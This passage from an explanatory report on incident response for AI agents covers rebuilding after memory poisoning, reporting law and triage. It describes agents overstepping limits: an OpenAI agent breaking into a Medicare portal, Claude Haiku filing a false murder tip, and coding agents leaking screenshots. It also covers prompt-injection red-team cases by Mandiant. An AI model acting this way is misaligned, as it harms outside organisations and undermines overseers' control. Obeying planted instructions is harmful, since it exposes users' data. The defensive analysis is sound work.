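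They also need a copy from before the compromise began, which may be much earlier than the day someone noticed it. The Mini Shai-Hulud packages first appeared at about 01:39 UTC on 19 May, so any reviewed copy of an agent's settings from 18 May should be free of this hook. Memory poisoning is seldom so easy to date. An agent might have saved a bad rule in September and first followed it in December, so every backup since September would contain the rule. If the team can't date the first bad entry, it is safer not to restore the memory at all.

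For a coding agent with a command line and lasting memory, the rebuild could go as follows.

1. Preserve the old files as read-only evidence, and keep the old installation switched off.
2. Reinstall the host if the attacker's code ran on it, or if nobody can rule that out.
3. Check every repository the agent could change, including branches that nobody uses, before downloading any of them to the clean machine.
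4. Install the harness from its vendor, then add reviewed settings and approved versions of skills and tool servers.
5. Start with empty memory and no old transcripts. Recreate scheduled tasks by hand.
6. Remove suspect documents from any knowledge base and rebuild its search index from what remains, because the old index may still contain their text.
7. Issue new credentials, with the narrowest permissions that will do the job, and put them only on the rebuilt system.

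People, or simple scripts that people have checked, should carry out these steps. If the team asks the compromised agent to clean up its memory, the agent will load the planted instruction before it starts work.

Agents that share memory or exchange messages should be rebuilt together. Otherwise, an agent the team hasn't rebuilt yet could pass the instruction back to one that is already clean.

Discarding an agent's memory can erase what users spent months teaching it about how they like to work. The team could keep the old notes where the agent can't load them and let each user choose which to restore. This is easy with a few dozen notes, but a knowledge base of 100,000 documents is too large to review by hand. For that, the team could restore a copy from a trusted date and then add newer documents in batches, starting with those from known authors.

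Some incidents don't need a rebuild. The runaway accounting agent stopped causing harm when its run ended, and its developers could trace the fault to a corrupted record. An invoice agent without a command line or memory keeps very little that could carry a compromise into the next session. The full procedure makes sense when someone else steered the agent and the agent could write to something it would later reload.

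### Effects that nobody can roll back

A rebuilt agent may be clean while its earlier actions are still causing harm. Databases often group changes into a transaction, so that either all take effect or none do. Li and colleagues found no equivalent for an agent's tasks, which may combine reversible steps, such as writing a file, with irreversible ones, such as sending an email. They list rolling back effects that have already left the sandbox as an open problem.

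The alternative is to compensate for such effects one by one. The team first needs a list of everything the agent did outside its own host during the incident, based on the records of the systems that carried out the actions. For each action, the team can record who was affected, what can still be reversed and who will deal with the rest.

| Effect | What may still be reversible | What remains to be done |
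|---|---|---|
| An email with customer data | Usually nothing after delivery | Ask the recipient to delete it, and find out whose data it contained |
| A payment | The bank may recall it if asked quickly | Pursue the recipient or an insurer for the rest |
| An outside guest on calendar events | The guest's access to future updates | Change meeting links and treat the details as known |
| A key in a public repository | The repository, if the team can delete it | Replace the key, since someone may have copied it |
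| A malicious software package | The published version | Warn everyone who may have installed it |
| A message to another agent | The message itself | Check what that agent saved and did after reading it |

The calendar rule from Huang and colleagues' study shows why the list has to cover the whole period. An agent that followed the rule for a month would have exposed every meeting it created in that time, not just the one where somebody noticed the strange guest. Removing the rule from the agent's memory would not remove the guest from those events.

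A repository can look untouched after its secrets have been stolen. According to SafeDep, the Mini Shai-Hulud malware could use a suitable GitHub token to add a build workflow that collected a repository's secrets, then delete the record of the run and return the branch to its earlier version. If the malware had a token that could change a repository, the safe assumption is that the repository's secrets were stolen and need replacing.

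Undoing the agent's changes can also cause damage. If a team restores a whole order database to its state before the hijack, it also erases the genuine orders customers have placed since. Reversing the agent's changes individually takes longer but preserves those orders, provided the database log identifies which changes were the agent's.

Li and colleagues warn that an agent may repeat an irreversible action, such as sending an email, when it resumes an interrupted task. Responders should clear half-finished work from the agent's queues before restarting it. They should also give each refund or correction its own reference number, so that two people working through the same list don't pay a customer twice.

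### Tests before restart

Before the agent returns to service, the team should test the rebuilt system with temporary credentials and invented data. It should first check that the agent starts from its reviewed baseline. The team can compare a fingerprint of every settings file, skill and instruction file with the approved copy, then run a session, restart the machine and compare them again. It should investigate any unexplained change. The team should also watch for unexpected connections for longer than a few minutes. Mini Shai-Hulud's background service contacted GitHub only once an hour, so a ten-minute check would probably have missed it.

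The logs and the stop controls both need a live test. To test the logs, the team can have the agent perform one harmless action and attempt one forbidden action, then confirm that both appear in a record the agent can't edit. The agencies also want operators to confirm the stop controls before a restart. To test those, the team can have the agent start a background job and a sub-agent, then stop everything and check the operating system's process list to confirm that nothing is still running. The team can also revoke a test token and confirm that the service refuses it.

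The last test is to replay the incident against the new controls. For the support agent that sent order histories to an outsider, the team would set up a test copy with fake orders and a mail server that delivers nothing. The team should first replay the harmful tool call directly, using a script in place of the model, and then give the test copy the planted ticket. If the mail service has withdrawn the agent's permission to email outsiders, it will refuse the call whatever the model decides. A refusal is strong evidence that this route is blocked, but the team should also try others, such as a shell command.

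Replaying the ticket with the real model is a much weaker test, because even a few dozen clean runs can miss an instruction that works only occasionally. The replay also covers only the attack the team already knows about, and a small change can reverse the result. With Huang and colleagues' reminder in place, OpenClaw never saved the calendar rule from a PDF, but it saved the rule 66.7% of the time when the same words arrived as plain text. A company whose incident began with a PDF could have replayed that file, seen no failures and returned the agent to service while it was still easy to poison.

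A test on a copy with a fresh memory can show whether the agent would save a new bad instruction, but not whether an old one survives in the real system. Even a test on a copy with the real memory may miss a hidden rule, because the rule might depend on something missing from the test. Matsuoka lists dates, particular organisations, particular tools and combinations of messages as possible triggers, and concludes that testing for all of them is impractical.

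Even if the agent passes every test, the team should return it to service in stages. The support agent could begin by drafting replies for staff to send, then send replies without attachments, and only later regain access to full order histories. Meanwhile, the mail system should block and report any message to the address used in the original attack. If the agent tries to use that address again, it is a strong sign that the clean-up missed a copy of the instruction.

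## Who must be told, and who is responsible

Some reporting deadlines expire long before a team has rebuilt its agent, and often before anyone knows why it misbehaved. But many of these laws apply based on the harm, regardless of how the team classifies the incident. If a support agent emails European customers' order histories to a stranger, the company has a data breach whether an attacker planted an instruction in a ticket or the agent mixed up two addresses.

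### Triggers and deadlines

Six regimes in Europe and the United States are especially relevant. These are their main terms, simplified, as lawmakers or regulators first adopted them, except for CIRCIA (the US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act), which still lacks a final rule.

| Regime | Who must report | Trigger | Deadline | Attack or malfunction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, the EU's data protection law | The organisation that decides how the data is used | A security breach that exposes, alters or destroys personal data, unless a risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours after becoming aware | Both |
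| NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive | Organisations in listed sectors, such as energy and health | Severe disruption or financial loss, or considerable damage to others | Warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72, final report a month later | Both |
| US securities rule | Public companies | A cybersecurity incident that the company judges material to investors | Four business days after that judgement | Both, if "unauthorized" |
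| CIRCIA | Critical-infrastructure organisations that the final rule covers | A substantial cyber incident | 72 hours, or 24 hours after paying a ransom | Attack; malfunction unclear |
| EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Death, serious harm, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days, or less for the gravest cases | Both |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest AI models | A "critical safety incident", such as loss of control that injures someone | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Both |

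CIRCIA's duties are not yet in force. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form as CIRCIA Rule Awaits White House* reports that CISA sent the final rule for White House review on 1 October 2026 and that the review was still pending on 11 November. SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the AI Act's high-risk rules, then due in August 2026, and to allow 96 hours for GDPR notices. Each EU country also has its own law to implement NIS2. A company should therefore confirm the current terms before an incident.

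A deletion can be a data breach even if nobody saw the data, because the GDPR's definition includes accidental loss and destruction. A product team whose coding agent wiped a customer database may therefore have to notify a privacy regulator, which the team might not think to do. The exception is when the loss is unlikely to put anyone at risk, perhaps because a backup restored everything within minutes.

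Under NIS2, the first warning should indicate whether the organisation suspects an unlawful or malicious act, so the organisation has to report on the cause without waiting until it is certain. Slides from a NIST workshop, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), warn against deadlines that leave no time for thorough analysis. Staged reporting partly answers that concern, because a company can first report that its agent sent out customer data for unknown reasons, then add the planted ticket when someone finds it.

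SB 53 and the AI Act mostly concern companies that build AI. A retailer that rents a support agent is not developing a frontier model, so it has no reporting duty under SB 53, and its agent is unlikely to count as high-risk under the AI Act. SB 53 also covers only incidents that involve death, injury, catastrophic harm or a materially greater risk of catastrophe, so most agent incidents would fall outside it.

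### Valid credentials and "lawful authority"

Under some US laws, the agent's permissions could affect whether an event counts as an incident. The first part of the federal definition covers an occurrence that jeopardises information "without lawful authority". The support agent's login was valid, and its account had permission to read orders and send email.

One reading is that the agent therefore had authority, and the company merely dislikes how the agent used it. This test is practical because responders can apply it by checking a list of permissions. A related area of law also gives it some support. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police officer had used a valid login to look up a licence plate for money. The Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded "authorized access" under the main federal computer-crime statute, because his login gave him access to that database whatever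 the purpose of the search.

The other reading depends on whether the person who caused the disclosure had authority. The company allowed the agent to answer tickets, but it never allowed the ticket's author to see other customers' orders, and that person can't gain permission by tricking the agent. Account takeover strongly supports this reading, because a thief with a stolen password also presents valid credentials. If those made the access lawful, one of the most familiar kinds of incident would no longer meet the definition.

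The second reading is more persuasive for a hijacked agent, because the officer in *Van Buren* was an authorised user, unlike the ticket's author, and the court was interpreting different words in a criminal statute.

A malfunction is harder to classify because no outsider is involved whose authority could be questioned. The Securities and Exchange Commission addressed a similar problem when it adopted its 2023 rule, saying that an accidental occurrence can be "unauthorized" even without confirmed malicious activity. Under the general federal definition, whether a malfunction is unauthorized seldom matters because the second part of the definition covers violations of security policy. CIRCIA uses the phrase "without lawful authority" but has no such second part. If a power company's agent mistakenly shut down a control system using its own valid login, the company could argue that it had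 nothing to report.

Neither the court nor the Commission was interpreting "without lawful authority" or considering an AI agent. The question is best treated as open unless a company's lawyers find a decision that directly interprets the phrase. Until then, it is safer to assume that a hijacked agent acted without lawful authority.

### An intrusion reported as a vulnerability

OpenAI's breach of an Australian government portal shows how a mild label can slow both the sender and the recipient of a notice. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. An internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards had been asked to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one government body, it broke into the Medicare statistics portal early on 19 June, Australian time.

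OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs. OpenAI told Australia a month later. During that month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met the deputy prime minister and did not report the breach, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェント、オーストラリア政府の医療統計ポータルに不正アクセス* (2026). The article doesn't establish whether Altman knew about it.

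OpenAI eventually gave notice by sending an email about a "security vulnerability" to an inbox for tip-offs from the public. It wrote that its model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without a password. The model had then read parts of internal program files and created a small test file. This was an intrusion, but the email went into a queue for bug reports. Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, noticed the email almost 36 hours later, began validating the report after the weekend and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email.

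The law firm client alert *Responding To AI-Driven Cyber Incidents* (Legal 500, 2026) recommends treating a researcher's vulnerability report as a possible incident as well as a legal risk. Whoever reads the inbox for these reports could check every message for signs that a person or agent has already been inside the system. Any message that shows such signs should go to the incident team the same day.

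OpenAI was not the only party at fault. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that Australia's investigation would also examine why the government's systems missed the breach. The article quotes OpenAI as saying that its models "took actions we did not intend" and that the company found no evidence of access to patient records.

That lack of intent may matter in criminal law, because computer-crime laws often require a person to have meant to gain access. The reported facts don't suggest that anyone chose Australia's Medicare portal as a target. Australia's prime minister said the government would seek advice on whether anyone had committed an offence and whether to refer the case to the federal police, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*. Prosecutors in countries such as the United States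 have wide discretion, so the lawyer Ilia Kolochenko's argument in SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'* that they must investigate once a victim files a complaint is too sweeping there.

### A false tip without a break-in

On 18 July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages when it submitted a tip about an unsolved murder through a form on a Philadelphia police site. It claimed to recall someone matching the description, although the page described no suspect, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The site marked the tip as spam, and it never reached investigators.

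This event is hard to classify. Police found no unauthorised access or compromised data, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*, and there is no sign that an outsider steered the model. The event doesn't clearly meet the definition of a control incident either. According to Anthropic's report, quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the instructions barred logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". Whether the tip broke an implicit limit is a matter of judgement.

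Based on the published facts, probably none of the six regimes would have set a deadline for reporting the incident, but the police still called the delay "unacceptable". So a company that asks only whether the law requires a notice can misjudge what an affected organisation will expect.

| | Medicare portal (Australian dates) | Philadelphia tip (US dates) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acted | 19 June | 18 July |
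| Developer found out | By 12 August | 28 September |
| Developer gave notice | 10 September | 7 October |
| Total delay | 83 days | 81 days |

Reports usually give the Australian delay as 84 days. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, for example, counts from 18 June, the US date of the breach, to the Australian date of the notice. The Philadelphia dates come from the police, who were relaying what Anthropic had told them about the discovery. ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* dates the notice to 8 October, after Anthropic had finished its technical checks. The two sides met that day, which may explain the difference.

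The total delays were similar but had different causes. In the Philadelphia case, Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip and nine more to report it, so a strict notification deadline would have saved little time. A faster response depended on earlier detection, for example through a routine check of every form an agent submits to a real website. In the Australian case, a strict notification deadline could have saved about four weeks.

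Detection can also fail during a deliberate search. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three cases in which the company's models had entered real organisations' systems. Anthropic used an AI agent to search its transcripts and later acknowledged that the search had missed a set in which the models had internet access. In August it found a fourth incident in that set, dating from January, and then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts.

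In the January incident, according to SC Media, the model gained administrator access and viewed one person's personal information. If the GDPR applied to the attacked organisation, that organisation might have had to notify a regulator. But the 72-hour deadline would start only when it became aware of the breach, and Anthropic had the clearest record of what happened, so the organisation might not have had the facts it needed to report.

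### What the agencies want operators to report

The last three of the ten practices from NIST, NSA and CISA address this gap. Operators should notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised or exploited, including third parties that were not its final target. They should also give those parties' responders timelines and transcripts, and share lessons with model developers, evaluators and infrastructure providers. National Law Review summarises the practices in detail.

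Operators should first meet their legal duties to notify CISA and law enforcement. They can then voluntarily send details of control incidents and near-misses to NIST's AI centre and the NSA's security centre. The agencies want these reports to focus on what the agent did outside its limits, why it did so, and any system it compromised. Operators should also tell the public, where appropriate, as early as feasible, according to The Vanguard USA.

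The label does matter for the voluntary reports. A prompt injection falls outside the control-incident definition, so a company whose support agent was hijacked should first consider reporting to CISA and law enforcement. The new CISA reporting form may still be awkward to fill in. According to MeriTalk, the form includes a question about whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking techniques or an insider threat. An incident in which an agent followed instructions in a planted ticket doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories.

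The practices are voluntary, but National Law Review expects them to become a benchmark for whether a company acted reasonably. It also notes that they don't address legal privilege, which can keep a lawyer-directed investigation out of court. A company may worry that giving a victim its transcripts will weaken that protection. It can reduce the conflict between disclosure and privilege by keeping the factual record, which victims need quickly, separate from its lawyers' analysis. Some reporting may also become compulsory. The Vanguard USA describes a Senate bill that would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours.

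### Dividing duties between vendors and deployers

Several companies may be involved in running one support agent. A model provider runs the language model, an agent vendor supplies the harness, and a deployer uses the agent on its customers' data. The records are usually split among them.

| Party | Records it is likely to hold | What others need from it |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Model versions, requests and replies, if it keeps them | Preservation of those records, and notice of changes or known misbehaviour |
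| Agent vendor | Tool calls, refusals, settings and session records | A prompt copy of the agent's steps, and a search for other affected customers |
| Deployer | Sign-in, email and database logs, and the permissions it granted | Notice to regulators and customers, and an account of the actual harm |
| Affected outsider | Logs from the system the agent reached | A contact who can receive a warning and save the logs |

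A deployer that hands technical work to a vendor keeps its own legal duties. Under the GDPR, a vendor that processes data for a company must tell that company about a breach without undue delay, but the company still has to notify the regulator. The vendor may later have to pay for its mistake. Customers will expect answers from the company whose support desk they wrote to.

ExecutiveGov reports that participants in NIST's May workshop wanted contracts to include incident notification, audit rights, commitments to preserve evidence and clear lines of communication. If the notification clause covers only a "security breach", a vendor can decide that its agent merely malfunctioned and say nothing. A better trigger is any unauthorised or unexpected action that affects the customer's systems, data or accounts, whatever the suspected cause. The clause could require a first notice within 24 hours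 of discovery, sent to a named security contact rather than a general inbox.

The contract should also list the evidence the vendor must save. If the deployer has no contract with the model provider, the agent vendor has to get matching terms from the provider. Otherwise, the vendor could promise records that the provider has already deleted. National Law Review also recommends reviewing the terms on cooperation, confidentiality and indemnity (one party's promise to cover another's losses). Confidentiality terms should allow the deployer to pass evidence to regulators and affected outsiders.

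Legal 500 warns that an agent acting beyond its limits may create liability for the company that developed or deployed it and for the organisation it breached. Parties other than the victims can also bring claims. After the Hugging Face intrusion, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology sued OpenAI, which says the suit is "completely without merit", according to The Pulse of NH.

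Contracts can't help an organisation that never bought the agent, such as Services Australia or the Philadelphia police. A Mitiga contributor to TechRadar advises potential victims to make sure AI laboratories can easily find them, and to report what happened as an intrusion even if the laboratory calls it something else. One item on a readiness checklist from SANS, a security training organisation, is whether a company's response plan covers a breach caused by a vendor's internal test. The plan should include whom to call, what to request and what the company owes its own customers.

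## Choosing a classification in the first hour

A response plan also has to let people start work before anyone knows the cause. Kovrr points out that a competent team can revoke an agent's tokens and cut its outgoing traffic within minutes, but needs longer to decide what kind of incident it has. Finding the cause can take weeks, according to *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026), slides from In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that works with US intelligence agencies. Brennen recommends that every AI system have a short-term containment plan before deployment that covers what to do with the system during those weeks.

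A team therefore can't expect to find the right label in the first hour, but it can decide which lines of work to start and drop some of them as evidence comes in.

### How two published playbooks begin

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) is an industry project that writes shared security guidance. In the triage process of CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), responders first confirm that the event is a security incident, then assign it to one of five groups: data, model, deployment, infrastructure or user interaction.

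Both steps are hard when the cause is unknown. The deployment group includes both prompt injection and "rogue agentic AI", an agent that takes unexpected actions. CoSAI's example of a rogue agent is one that closes a curtain when its user says thanks. An instruction injected earlier could produce the same behaviour, so responders would have to find the cause before choosing between the two categories.

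The framework's playbook for prompt injection begins with a software scan for known malicious prompts. If the scan finds nothing, the playbook ends. Otherwise the next step depends on where the text came from.

| Source of the injected text | First action |
|---|---|
| A user's input | Suspend the session and have a person review the prompts |
| Retrieved web content | Re-rank, filter or remove the document |
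| The agent's configuration | Take the agent offline |

All three branches then alert the security team and log the incident. An attacker could get past the scan by phrasing an instruction in a new way, and the playbook would end there. The branch for web content also doesn't check what the agent did after reading the document; it only deals with the document itself. CoSAI's general advice on containment is broader and includes disabling an agent's tools, so a team should not use this playbook alone.

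In SC Media's eight-stage programme, responders first establish whether the agent acted outside its "task envelope", the tools and limits set for its task. They then trace each delegation back to a person to find out whose authority the agent acted on. They can do both without knowing whether there was an attacker, so this is a better way to start on an ambiguous case.

SC Media's sample detection rule raises an alert if any of four things happens:

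- a credential comes from an unexpected environment;
- the agent uses a tool that isn't on the task's list;
- its output is more than three standard deviations above the historical average;
- it makes more calls to other systems than its delegation allows.

A hijacked agent could avoid all four. The support agent that emailed order histories to an outsider used its own account and a permitted tool, and one attachment might not have looked unusually large.

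### What anyone has tested

Neither playbook appears to have a published test in a real incident or an exercise. CoSAI's *Defending AI Systems* (2025), which announced the framework, calls the playbooks "immediately usable" and mentions real-world case studies. Four of the framework's five case studies summarise research papers on attacks. The fifth is the 2019 Capital One breach, which exploited a misconfigured firewall and a flaw in a cloud application and did not involve AI agents. Responders didn't use the framework in any of the five. CoSAI recommends quarterly tabletop exercises, in which a team talks through an imagined incident. SC Media describes the detection stage of its playbook as a "target architecture" that most organisations can't yet build.

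Some related work has been tested more. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* tried out a draft playbook with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators, but the playbook covers how organisations share information, so the exercise helps little with classification.

*AIR* (2026) describes software that detects incidents in a running agent, guides the agent through containment and recovery, and then writes a rule to block similar plans in future. It reports strong results on a coding agent, an agent that controls a physical body and an agent that operates a computer. The design suits a malfunction well, but in a hijack an attacker may be steering the agent that carries out the containment, so responders would still need controls outside that agent. The experiments also did not test how a team chooses whom to call.

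### Five questions for triage

The procedure below draws on the incidents and experiments described so far, but it isn't a published method and nobody has tested it. It mostly asks what the agent could do, which a team can often answer from the agent's settings in a few minutes. The team can investigate why the agent acted later. They should treat "don't know" as the worse answer until someone has checked.

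| Question | Work to add | People to call |
|---|---|---|
| Could outside content have steered the agent? | If so, save everything it read and search for planted text | Someone who can read the agent's logs |
| Could it run code on the host? | If so, open a host investigation | Intrusion responders |
| Could it write state that later sessions load? | If so, keep it from restarting, and check its notes, settings and skills | The agent's developers |
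| Which credentials could it use? | Restrict each one at its issuer, and review what each account did | Login administrators and the owners of affected services |
| Does an independent record exist? | If not, widen the search and ask other services for their logs | Service owners and any vendor that hosts the agent |

To answer the first question, responders need the input as the model received it, because they can miss hidden instructions if they only read the agent's documents on a screen. Testers at Mandiant put an instruction in an image and displayed it at one pixel by one pixel. A person couldn't see it, but the model read the text and followed it.

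The second question can also mislead, because an agent with no command line may have a tool that runs code. In another Mandiant test, a chatbot handled attack code safely in ordinary conversation. But when the testers asked it to summarise the application's log, it loaded the same code into an automated browser, which gave the testers access to other cloud resources. This is also a reason not to ask a suspect agent to summarise its own logs.

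Tools can also contain hidden credentials. Mandiant's testers exploited a flaw in a chatbot's tool and recovered the key for looking up service tickets. A list of the keys in the agent's settings might not have included that one.

To answer the last question, the team needs a record that the agent couldn't have edited, and such a record may not exist. Microsoft warns that many organisations have not set up their AI systems to record signals such as unusual output, and may first hear of an incident from customers or social media.

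### Combining and revising the labels

The answers will often call for several lines of work at once. Take the support agent again, with some invented details. It reads customers' tickets, so outside content could have steered it. It has no command line, and its developers confirm that none of its tools runs code, so the team can leave the host alone. It keeps notes between sessions, and somebody has to check them. It has a database login and a mail account, and the mail server keeps its own log.

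The team could record this as "suspected hijack, with application, memory and identity work open" and set a time to review the label. If someone finds the outside address in a customer's ticket, the team can confirm the hijack and look for other tickets from the same author. If no ticket contains the address, and it differs by one letter from a real customer's, a mistake becomes much more likely. The product team could then take over, while the agent's email access stays restricted until the fix is ready.

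Finding one cause doesn't rule out another. Matsuoka warns that malicious code in a software package doesn't establish that the model has a learned backdoor. Teams probably make the reverse mistake more often, closing the host investigation because they found an odd line in the agent's memory and now have an explanation. They should close that investigation only if they have evidence about the host.

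Responders can start containment before they choose a classification. Matsuoka recommends turning off automatic forwarding and synchronisation and making shared storage read-only, in addition to revoking credentials and blocking outgoing traffic. These steps limit the spread even if nobody knows where the malicious instruction is.

When several lines of inquiry are open, each team may assume that another is in charge. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, recommends deciding in advance whether the security operations centre, the application team, the AI platform team or a joint group will be in charge. CoSAI's sample table of responsibilities makes an incident commander accountable for declaring an incident and for taking a model offline. The table has no column for identity specialists or for the owners of affected services, so an organisation that uses agents would want to add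 both.

### A rule for acting under uncertainty

Some work is too disruptive to start just in case. A full intrusion response may take a developer's laptop away for days and occupy several specialists. To decide whether it is worthwhile, a team needs rough estimates of three quantities:

- *p*, the probability that the agent is really compromised;
- *C*, the cost of an intrusion response that turns out to be unneeded;
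- *L*, the extra loss if the team handles a real compromise as a bug, compared with treating it as an intrusion from the start.

If the team launches an intrusion response, it wastes *C* whenever there is no compromise, so the expected waste is (1 − *p*) × *C*. If it treats the case as a bug, the expected extra loss is *p* × *L*. The intrusion response is the better choice when *p* × *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, which rearranges to:

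*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

For illustration, suppose *C* is $20,000 and *L* is $400,000. The threshold is then 20,000 / 420,000, or about 4.8%. If the team thinks there is a 10% chance of compromise, the expected cost is $40,000 for treating the case as a bug and $18,000 for the intrusion response.

The team doesn't need exact amounts, because only the ratio between *L* and *C* matters. If *L* is four times *C*, the threshold is 20%, and if they are equal, it is 50%. Even the ratio may be hard to judge early on. IT Brew's *How to catch and kill a rogue agent* cites a survey of IT leaders by the monitoring company WanAware. Nine in ten were confident they could find a rogue agent, but only 26% expected to gauge the damage within minutes. A team that has listed beforehand what the agent can reach will have a much better idea of *L*.

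Estimating *p* is harder still. Brennen reports that 95% of 169 publicly reported AI incidents between 1988 and 2021 did not involve an attacker. Like the 80% Gartner forecast that TechTarget reported, this figure isn't the probability for a particular agent, and most of the incidents predate such agents. Even taken literally, it would give a starting *p* of 5%, just above the threshold in the example. The rarity of attacks is therefore a weak reason to treat a case as a bug when *L* is large.

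The team should then update its estimate based on the evidence. Suppose it starts at 20% and searches independent logs that would reveal a planted instruction 70% of the time if there were one. If it finds nothing, *p* falls to about 7%, still above 4.8%. If it has only the agent's own transcript, which would reveal the instruction 30% of the time, finding nothing lowers *p* only to about 15%. These figures are also invented, but they show how a missing independent record can justify a wider response.

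The rule compares averages, so it isn't enough when the organisation couldn't survive the loss. A small company that would go bankrupt from a $400,000 loss should act at a lower probability than the formula gives.

### When stopping the agent is expensive

Now suppose the agent approves a retailer's payments, and a full intrusion response would take it offline for two days at a cost of $600,000. If *L* is still $400,000, the threshold rises to 60%. A team that was 40% sure of a compromise would keep treating the incident as a bug, which seems reckless for an agent that can move money.

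The formula covers only two options, but the team could also save the agent's records and require a person to approve any payment to a new recipient. Suppose this partial response costs $5,000 and would prevent $300,000 of the $400,000 loss. The table shows the expected cost of making the wrong choice, again with invented figures.

| Probability of compromise | Treat as a bug | Partial response | Full intrusion response |
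|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $4,000 | $5,950 | $594,000 |
| 10% | $40,000 | $14,500 | $540,000 |
| 60% | $240,000 | $62,000 | $240,000 |
| 90% | $360,000 | $90,500 | $60,000 |

The partial response has the lowest expected loss for any probability between about 1.6% and 86%. A high *C* is therefore mainly a reason to look for a narrower way to stop the harm, and only sometimes a reason to do nothing. Brennen lists "surveillance vs. interdiction", the choice between watching a system and stepping in, among the topics a response policy should cover. An organisation that works out its partial responses in advance won't have to choose between those extremes during an incident.

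### Alert fatigue and needless shutdowns

A threshold of 4.8% means accepting up to 20 unneeded intrusion responses for each real compromise. At $20,000 each, those 20 responses cost $400,000, which equals the loss prevented by responding to the real compromise. But a team that has just had 19 false alarms is unlikely to give the next alert its full attention. *C* also rises with the number of alerts, because each unneeded response takes people away from another incident.

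Agents may produce many alerts. IT Brew reports that CrowdStrike found detected risky behaviour growing 2.5 times as fast among agents as among people. CrowdStrike sells detection software, and risky behaviour is a much broader category than compromise, but someone still has to review the alerts.

SC Media acknowledges that narrow conditions in its rule miss new kinds of failure, while broad ones flag legitimate work. If the volume of an agent's output were normally distributed, about 0.135% of ordinary runs would be more than three standard deviations above the average. A company with 10,000 runs a day would get 13 or 14 false alerts daily from that condition alone. Mandiant suggests watching for illogical sequences of tools, such as a database query followed immediately by a call to an outside service. This might catch the support agent's email, but it could also flag many ordinary replies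 about a customer's order.

An alert that suggests an attack can also turn out to involve real harm but no attacker. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (2026) describes a leak that the security company Glow Labs named PixelLeak. Developers at more than 300 organisations had asked coding agents to prove that a change to a screen worked. GitHub accepts images for code reviews only through a browser, and the agents worked from the command line, so some posted the screenshots in public repositories instead. At one manufacturer, an agent created a public repository in a developer's personal account and uploaded billing records.

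From outside, this looks a lot like theft, because internal material has gone to an unfamiliar account on an approved site and the agent used a valid login. Nobody had hijacked these agents, but the companies still needed to take down the images and find out whose data they contained. The triage questions would also have helped. At one software vendor, more than a dozen agents saved the method as a skill within a week and uploaded over a thousand screenshots and recordings. Stopping one session there would have left the skill in place.

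Teams should therefore record whether each alert involved an attacker and whether anything needed fixing. Over time, the first of these gives them their own estimate of *p*. If 200 alerts of one kind have led to a single confirmed compromise, *p* is around 0.5%, and a full intrusion response to each is hard to justify. The estimate depends on how well the alerts were investigated, since an alert closed without investigation is not evidence of an accident.

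Needless shutdowns can make later incidents harder to detect, because a developer who keeps losing access to an approved agent has a reason to run one under a personal account. In the manufacturer's case, the security team missed the leak because it happened outside the company's GitHub organisation. Automatic responses are easier to defend when they are narrow and reversible, such as holding one upload for approval, and a person decides on anything larger.

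### One case under four labels

The Mandiant test mentioned earlier shows how much the label can change. Testers persuaded a company's internal assistant that it was helping with an authorised security test, and it copied private code to the testers' repository on GitHub, an approved site. According to Help Net Security, the assistant also managed the company's CI/CD pipelines, the automated systems that build, test and release software.

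The published account describes the attack but not a response, so every response in the table is an inference. The word "added" marks invented details about the company's systems.

| Classification | Whom the team calls | What it stops | What records it keeps | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehaving application | The assistant's developers | The session, and uploads to unknown accounts | The conversation and the assistant's log | A cloud key in the copied code (added), which still works |
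| Operating-system intrusion | Intrusion responders | The assistant's processes and its server's outgoing traffic (server added) | The server's disk, memory and connections (added) | The copy on GitHub, which isolating the server doesn't affect |
| Compromised identity | Login administrators and the owners of the code repositories | The assistant's access to internal repositories | Sign-in and repository logs (added) | The conversation that steered the assistant, and any note it saved (added) |
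| Control incident | The assistant's operator and the model's provider | This assistant and others with the same model and set-up (others added) | The instructions, model version and transcript (added) | The outsider, if nobody reads the conversation closely |

The control-incident label is wrong here because, according to National Law Review, the definition excludes actions that an adversarial source directed, and the testers acted as one. In the first hour, however, someone who saw only the upload might reasonably suspect that the agent had exceeded its task, as in PixelLeak. Reading the conversation is the quickest way to tell whether an adversary directed the agent or it exceeded its task on its own.

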